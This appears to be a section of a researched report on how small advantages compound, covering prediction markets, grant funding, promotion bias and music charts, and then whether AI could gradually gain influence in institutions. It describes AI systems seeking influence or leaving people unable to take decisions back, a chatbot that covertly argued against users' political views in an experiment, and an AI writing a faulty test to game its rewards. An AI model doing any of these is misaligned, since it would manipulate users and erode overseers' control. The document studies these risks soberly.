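In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Automated traders look for inconsistent prices. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) distinguishes between inconsistencies within one market and those across several related ones. For example, if "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 in the same market, a bot can buy both for 97 cents and be certain of getting $1. Across related markets, a contract on a team winning the championship may cost more than one on the same team reaching the final, even though the team has to reach the final to win.

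These profits carry almost no risk, but they are scarce. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) searched for such trades on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, and found that the most successful account had made $2,009,632. The study describes the volume of arbitrage as modest compared with that on cryptocurrency exchanges. A bot can buy only as many contracts as other people are offering at the wrong price, and each purchase helps to correct that price.

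Arbitrage is only part of what frequent traders do. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) grouped everyone who had traded on election markets at Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, by number of trades. The last column shows profit after fees as a share of the money traded.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
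| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Someone with more than 5,000 trades is probably using an algorithm, but may just be watching the market all day. The most active group gains $1.50 for every $100 it trades. That could be a high return on these traders' starting money, because they can trade the same $100 repeatedly.

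The table does not show that their money compounds, because it doesn't track anyone over time. It also can't separate skill from survival, because people who lose early often stop, which leaves them in the groups with few trades. The poker records had the same problem. The most active traders also trade mostly with each other. If both sides of each trade count equally toward the total, at least seven tenths of their trading must be within the group, because everyone else accounts for only about a fifth of the money.

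Bots can win only as much as other people are willing to lose. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), a critical article from a think tank, gives one estimate of that sum in its title. On Polymarket, more than half of all accounts that bet on the 2026 US midterm elections lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. That figure alone is little evidence about bots, since one side of every bet has to lose.

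### Researchers on either side of a cutoff

An early gain in a career can improve a person's later chances, but this effect is hard to distinguish from talent. A scientist who wins one grant and then another may simply be good. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, addressed this problem by studying a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the applications, and everyone above a cutoff gets the money. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same scores, so which of them won was largely luck.

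Small differences in score had large consequences. Of the applicants who barely won the first grant, 26 percent later won the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who barely lost. Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners had received on average €40,000 more in funding than the narrow losers after four years, and about €180,000 more after eight. Eventually, 28 percent of the narrow winners became full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

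The gap grew by about €10,000 a year at first and €35,000 a year later. That looks like compounding but may partly reflect the timing of the grants. The later competitions offer between €800,000 and €2 million each, and recent graduates aren't ready for most of them, so even a constant advantage would produce a larger gap once researchers began entering them.

Narrow losers were also less likely to apply for the mid-career grant: 40 percent did, compared with 59 percent of narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of the losers and 44 percent of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have won the grant instead of 10 percent. Their lower application rate therefore accounts for roughly a third of the difference between the groups, though the extra applicants might have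 done worse than those who did apply.

The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from winners having had time to write better proposals. It does not seem to come from better research, since Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations, before or after the award. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, also found that winners later raised more money without producing more or better-cited work overall, although women who won became more widely cited.

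The Dutch effect is probably larger than usual. At six other funders in Europe and North America, about 20 percent of applicants just above the cutoff later won a grant, compared with 18 percent of those just below it. Across all applicants, earlier winners' advantage came mainly from applying more often, and reviewers did not clearly score them higher.

This evidence measures how an early lead produces further gains, not the effect of greater skill. The people on either side of the cutoff started out equally skilled, and luck gave one side the lead.

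### A small bias over many promotions

Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996) used a computer model to test what would happen if a company's managers rated men very slightly higher than women at every promotion. Valian (2005) describes the model in *Beyond Gender Schemas*. The simulated company had eight levels, with fewer jobs at each level than at the one below, and started with equal numbers of men and women at every level. Being male accounted for 1 percent of the variation in promotion. After many rounds of promotion, men held 65 percent of the top-level jobs.

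A bias toward men that explains 1 percent of the variation in evaluation scores is larger than it sounds. It means that the average man scores about 0.2 standard deviations above the average woman, and that a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman about 56 percent of the time. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of research on women in academia, describes the bias as a 1 percent downgrade in women's evaluations, which is a different measure.

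There are seven steps from the bottom level to the top. If each contributed equally, the ratio of men to women would rise by about 9 percent per step, turning equal numbers at the bottom into 65 men for every 35 women at the top. The gap widens even though the bias stays the same, because only people selected at one step can be considered at the next.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald rebuilt the simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (2024) and found that the result takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to appear. It also requires the bias to stay constant and people to leave at random, at a low and steady rate. The effect is weaker if leaving depends more on performance.

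Two of the original researchers later helped build a more detailed version with five to seven levels, described in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007). Women did better in smaller companies, where people compete fewer times on the way up. Even with a 5 percent bias, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the 17 percent the researchers were trying to explain. Separating operating jobs from support jobs reduced women's share of chief executives to between 25 and 30 percent without any bias in the ratings, and adding the 5 percent bias reduced it to between 5 and 10 percent. In this model, a small bias can produce a clear gap at the top, but it doesn't explain all of the real one.

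### Songs that start level

Under the feedback model earlier in the report, the effects of early luck should never fade when a lead produces further gains. Testing that directly requires running the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They showed 14,341 people a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

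Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads measured each song's quality, at least as this audience judged it. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. If quality alone decided success, each song would do equally well in all eight.

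In every world where people could see download counts, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did in the group that chose without counts. The worlds also differed from each other in which songs became popular, by more than random halves of the group without counts did. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them in a grid.

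A simple model shows how much early luck could matter. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first few choices can change the shares a lot, but later ones hardly change them. After thousands of listeners, a song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

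The participants followed the crowd much less blindly than that. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from people with quite different backgrounds and tastes.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, tested more directly whether an early lead lasts. The researchers reversed the counts, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. So feedback locked in early luck among songs of similar quality, but a large enough difference in quality overcame it.

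Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where songs also have advertising and reviews. Their participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. The experiment shows that feedback can make success less predictable, but the size of the effect in a small test with unknown bands isn't a good estimate of its size in the music business.

### Why some leads stop growing

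A lead can compound while profits are reinvested, until the strategy reaches its capacity, the most money it can use. Someone who starts with $1 million and earns 40 percent a year on everything reaches $10 billion in about 27 years. At 10 percent a year it takes 97 years. If the strategy's capacity is $10 billion, each then earns a fixed sum a year. In the trading races there was almost no period of compounding, because even a very rich firm can't win more than the few shares on offer at the old price.

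Rivals who copy a fund's methods can stop its growth long before it reaches capacity. Suppose copying halves the fund's annual return every five years, from 40 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the sixth and 10 percent in the eleventh. Even if the fund reinvests all its profits forever, it never exceeds about 17 times its starting size. A fund that kept earning 40 percent would pass that size in its ninth year.

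Simons refused to explain how Medallion made its money, which probably helped its edge last for more than three decades. Polymarket traders can't keep their methods nearly as private, because anyone can look up what each account has bought. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) studies people who use these records to copy successful accounts. The copiers buy slightly later, usually at a worse price, and their purchases use up some of the opportunity. Exchanges may also invite new competitors. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi actively recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds. These firms compete with the traders already there, though for an ordinary user they may just be stronger opponents.

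A few traders can account for most of a market's activity even when no single trader's lead keeps growing. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of Polymarket addresses that post standing offers account for 84.1 percent of the trading against such offers. Competition among those addresses may still eliminate most of their profits.

The people who run a market or a competition can also limit the winner's advantage. An exchange could end the speed races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them together. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make it 17 percent cheaper for investors to find someone to trade with. A music site can weaken the feedback if it doesn't sort songs by popularity.

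Bol and colleagues suggest that research funders stop telling reviewers about applicants' earlier awards. They also suggest telling applicants who narrowly missed a grant how close they came, so that more of them apply again. The second idea looks more promising at the six other funders, where earlier winners got ahead mainly because they kept applying.

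## Could a capable AI gain influence in institutions this way?

Research funders can limit an early winner's advantage because they set the rules of the competition. Several AI researchers worry that an AI system's advantage could let it influence the rules. They argue that AI systems could gain influence over companies, governments and public opinion in many small steps, until people could no longer undo those steps. Critics think institutions are too unpredictable or change too slowly for this to happen.

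### From useful advice to lost influence

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A system can learn to persuade a voter to back a candidate by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't use this method to learn how to help the voter decide whether that candidate would be good for the country, because nobody can score the answer quickly.

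AI therefore makes organisations better at whatever they measure. A police force may aim to reduce crime but measure reported crime, which it can also lower by discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to design the fixes too, and that AI also works toward something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for some time.

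Christiano describes a second danger, in which some AI systems seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to gain more of it. At first it would gain influence by being useful, for instance by giving officials advice good enough that they come back for more. Eventually, people might depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed together. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

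Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar outcome without any AI that seeks influence. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens in several steps:

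- Firms that have a person check every decision are slower than their rivals, so competition pushes them to let AI decide.
- As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and their choices steer less of the economy.
- Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Like some oil-rich states, they then have less reason to listen to their citizens.
- Companies that profit from AI use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.

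Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this and tried to stop it, a remedy in one area could weaken their position in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

The steps resemble the compounding lead in the earlier model because each gain makes the next one easier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to respond, but it would not by itself return the decisions they had already handed over.

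### Does long-range strategy pay?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation improves forecasts for the next few days, but far enough ahead it does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, where someone can test a design before building it, but only slightly better, if at all, at running a company for ten years.

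Barak and Edelman also say that people will have AI tools of their own, so the usual picture of a contest between humans and AI is wrong. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent. But in the same data, the heads of larger companies had scored higher than the heads of smaller ones, so the ability may still help. The scores are also weak evidence about a system whose ability is far outside the human range.

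One reader pointed out below the essay that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so a general argument about diminishing returns can't rule out the danger. Another noted that scientists also follow plans that take decades to produce results, which blurs the line between short-term and long-term work. Chess gives another reason for doubt. According to Barak and Edelman themselves, teams of humans and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans would now add nothing.

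Libratus's small gains added up over 120,000 hands of poker, even though it had no plan that ran from one hand to the next. This suggests that an AI that is good only at short tasks could also gain a lot if it did enough of them.

A chief executive might make ten major decisions a year, with an edge of 0.1 standard deviations on each over the head of a rival firm. After ten years, the executive would still be behind 16 percent of the time through bad luck. A purchasing system that makes 10,000 decisions a year needs an edge of only 0.02 standard deviations on each to be ahead 98 percent of the time after one year. These figures assume that the decisions within each job are independent and equally important, though one major executive decision may matter more than a thousand purchases.

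Barak and Edelman could accept all this and still argue that the gains from short tasks go to the people who assign them. The dispute would then be more about who directs AI than about how well it plans.

### How fast would organisations hand over decisions?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that organisations will give AI much control soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will take decades, because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each take time. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, for example, a language model is a method and a code editor built on it is a product. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

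AI Futures Project expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes their evidence at length. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that a complex tool can pass its tests and then fail in use. A tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases once hospitals started using it.

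AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours.

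These figures are about two years old, and they measure use rather than control. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. To test the argument about lost influence, researchers would need to track how many decisions an organisation lets AI make without review, and how often it returns those decisions to people.

Small differences in those rates can change the outcome by decades. If a ministry lets AI make 1 percent of its decisions without review, and that share grows by 5 percent each month (to 1.05 percent after the first), it reaches half of all decisions in just under seven years. If officials also take back 4 percent of the delegated decisions each month, leaving net growth of 1 percent, it takes about 33 years. If they take back more than 5 percent, the share shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that taking decisions back will get harder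 as the share grows, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep that ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit in both, since much of the remaining error is unavoidable. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level.

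### One conversation or eight weeks

Persuasion experiments now give some direct evidence on this question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

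The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

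Forty-three of the debaters came back to train against the AI in two four-hour sessions, where they could chat with it and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with them. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to reply with 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

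In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. These results are strong evidence that trained humans are not near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to charity is hardly against a person's interests.

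Five to ten months later, most of the change in opinion had faded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If a person had one such conversation every ten months, and each added 12.9 points that faded to 1.9 by the next, the total would never exceed about 15 points. More frequent conversations might build up a larger effect, but people would have to keep agreeing to them.

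*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After a month, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

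Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point after eight weeks of covert argument and by 21 points after the single open conversation. The 95 percent range for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

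One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The covert effect did not visibly build up either. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth, and people whose earlier chats offered more openings for persuasion were no more persuaded, although they had over twice as many persuasive conversations. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because even the group with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the effect with more exposure.

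Timing also explains some of the gap between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert arguments took place weeks before the final survey. If changes in opinion fade as Hackenburg and colleagues found, much of the 21-point effect would soon disappear too.

Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they did not send detectably fewer messages. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully or train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try. That would probably change more minds but also be easier for users and outside auditors to spot.

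### A firm, a ministry and an election

In the games, a small edge produced a reliable lead because play was repeated, the score was clear and the opponent kept playing. The lead compounded where gains also carried over and nothing reduced the leader's advantage. Institutions meet only some of these conditions. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured an AI's edge in any of the three settings over several years.

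| | Firm | Ministry | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Yes for prices and purchases, hardly for strategy | Yes for permits and benefits, hardly for new laws | Only every few years |
| Clear score | Profit, though luck affects it heavily | Only partial measures | Votes |
| Gains carry over | Yes, through reinvestment | Partly, if officials rely more on advice that worked | Partly, since winners hold office but opinions fade |
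| Opponents stay | Rivals do, but customers can leave | Most citizens have no choice | Parties do, but voters can ignore a chatbot |
| What pulls a leader back | Copying, competition law, limited markets | Courts, parliament, a change of government | Rival campaigns, scrutiny |

Of these institutions, the firm is most like a game, because it makes thousands of similar decisions, learns from the results and can reinvest what it earns, up to the sort of limit that trading funds face. But its rivals can buy the same AI model, and then none of them has an edge. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still applies, because each firm may have to let AI make more decisions to keep up. People's influence could therefore shrink across the whole industry even if no firm gets ahead.

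A ministry has no score like the one in a game, so an AI can't easily learn by trial and error what good policy is, and officials can't easily tell whether its advice is good. Christiano's concern about measures applies especially here. A benefits office that counts completed cases may look better every year while it turns away people who should have been paid.

A ministry has no rival competing for the same citizens, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to have a similar effect. Courts and parliaments can overrule a ministry, but that protection weakens if judges and legislators get their advice from the same AI model as the ministry's officials, because they may then make the same mistakes.

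An election has a clear score but very few rounds, so a campaign can't count on luck evening out. But a campaign can repeat its persuasion across millions of voters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, voters have to take part in a conversation for it to persuade them, which isn't true of an advertisement.

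Even 1 percentage point could decide a close race. If a quarter of 10 million voters use a chatbot that moves 1 percent of its users from one candidate to the other, 25,000 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the lead changes by 50,000. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income, where few people have firm views. Rival campaigns could also use their own AI.

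Covert persuasion would weaken one defence that worked against Cicero in Diplomacy, where every player could count the leader's supply centres and see when to unite. A political party can see that it is losing support but may not be able to tell that a chatbot is the cause.

### Ten thousand copies of one model

An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, so an AI could play in a day as many rounds as a person plays in a lifetime. These rounds aren't fully independent, because the copies share weaknesses. If one copy misreads a tax rule, for example, the others may too.

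Let ρ be the correlation between the luck in any two decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always go right or wrong together. With a standard deviation of σ for each decision, the total over n decisions has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The second term is the shared luck, and it grows with the square of n, as fast as the square of the average gain. The total is therefore only as reliable as that of

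n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With 10,000 decisions and a correlation of just 0.01, that is about 99. A million decisions would be worth barely 100, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

For the purchasing system with an edge of 0.02, shared errors reduce the chance of being ahead after 10,000 decisions from 98 percent to 58 percent, though the average gain stays the same. If each year brings a new set of shared errors, ten years count as about 990 independent decisions, and the chance rises to 74 percent. If the same flaw persists throughout, the chance stays at 58 percent.

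The correlation of 0.01 is only an illustration, and the real figure would vary with the task. Copies may share little luck if they bargain over unrelated goods, but most of it if they all rely on one economic forecast. Copies also share weaknesses, so someone who finds a reliable trick against one, as researchers did against the Go program KataGo, can use it against all of them.

The errors that copies of a model share may matter more to society than their small advantage over humans. An organisation that replaces 10,000 clerks with copies of one model may make fewer mistakes on average but make them all at once. Christiano's worst case begins with this kind of failure, as automated systems break down one after another following a shock such as a war or a cyberattack.

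### Who would hold the influence?

When an AI wins something, a person usually keeps it. The poker bots' operators took the winnings, and the users in Project Deal kept whatever their agents saved. If a company uses AI to win customers or a party uses it to win votes, the company or party gains the influence, not the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish between people who use persuasive AI and those who supply it. Well-funded campaigns may have the best systems, which would widen existing differences. If every campaign has the same systems, the suppliers still gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap AI could also help small charities and local activists, who can't afford professional persuaders.

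To gain influence of its own, an AI would need aims that last beyond a single task and some way to keep what it wins. The games show what a skilled player can do, but they offer no evidence about either of these, or about whether a model would try to gain influence unasked. Ataraxos plays to win because its designers rewarded it for winning, and captured pieces are of no use to it after the game ends.

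Barak and Edelman think training on short tasks is unlikely to produce such aims. In their example, an AI writes software and also the tests that will later grade its work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it and collect easy rewards afterwards. But training that rewards each task separately doesn't favour taking the initial loss. This argument is weaker for AI agents trained on long projects, where an early loss can pay off later. Christiano's concern is broader, since he thinks many different aims could lead a system to seek influence. Evidence on this has to come from studying the models themselves.

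People can also give an AI influence willingly, so it doesn't have to beat anyone. An organisation may let an AI make decisions because they seem better than its staff's, or because the AI costs less. But letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is very different from letting it govern a society.

That distinction is clear at the extremes, but an organisation can move from one to the other without noticing. A ministry might first ask an AI to rank housing applications. Later, its officials approve the top-ranked applications without reading them, and eventually they ask the AI to suggest new ranking rules. Each request is a task, but by the end the AI largely determines who gets a home. At every stage its advice may be better than the officials' own judgement, so they would keep relying on it more.

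How much this matters depends on whether people can take the work back from the AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workers could stop any attempt to replace them. A ministry with one AI ranking system is far from that point if it still employs people who can do the job. It could test whether they can by having them process the applications without the AI for a few weeks each year.
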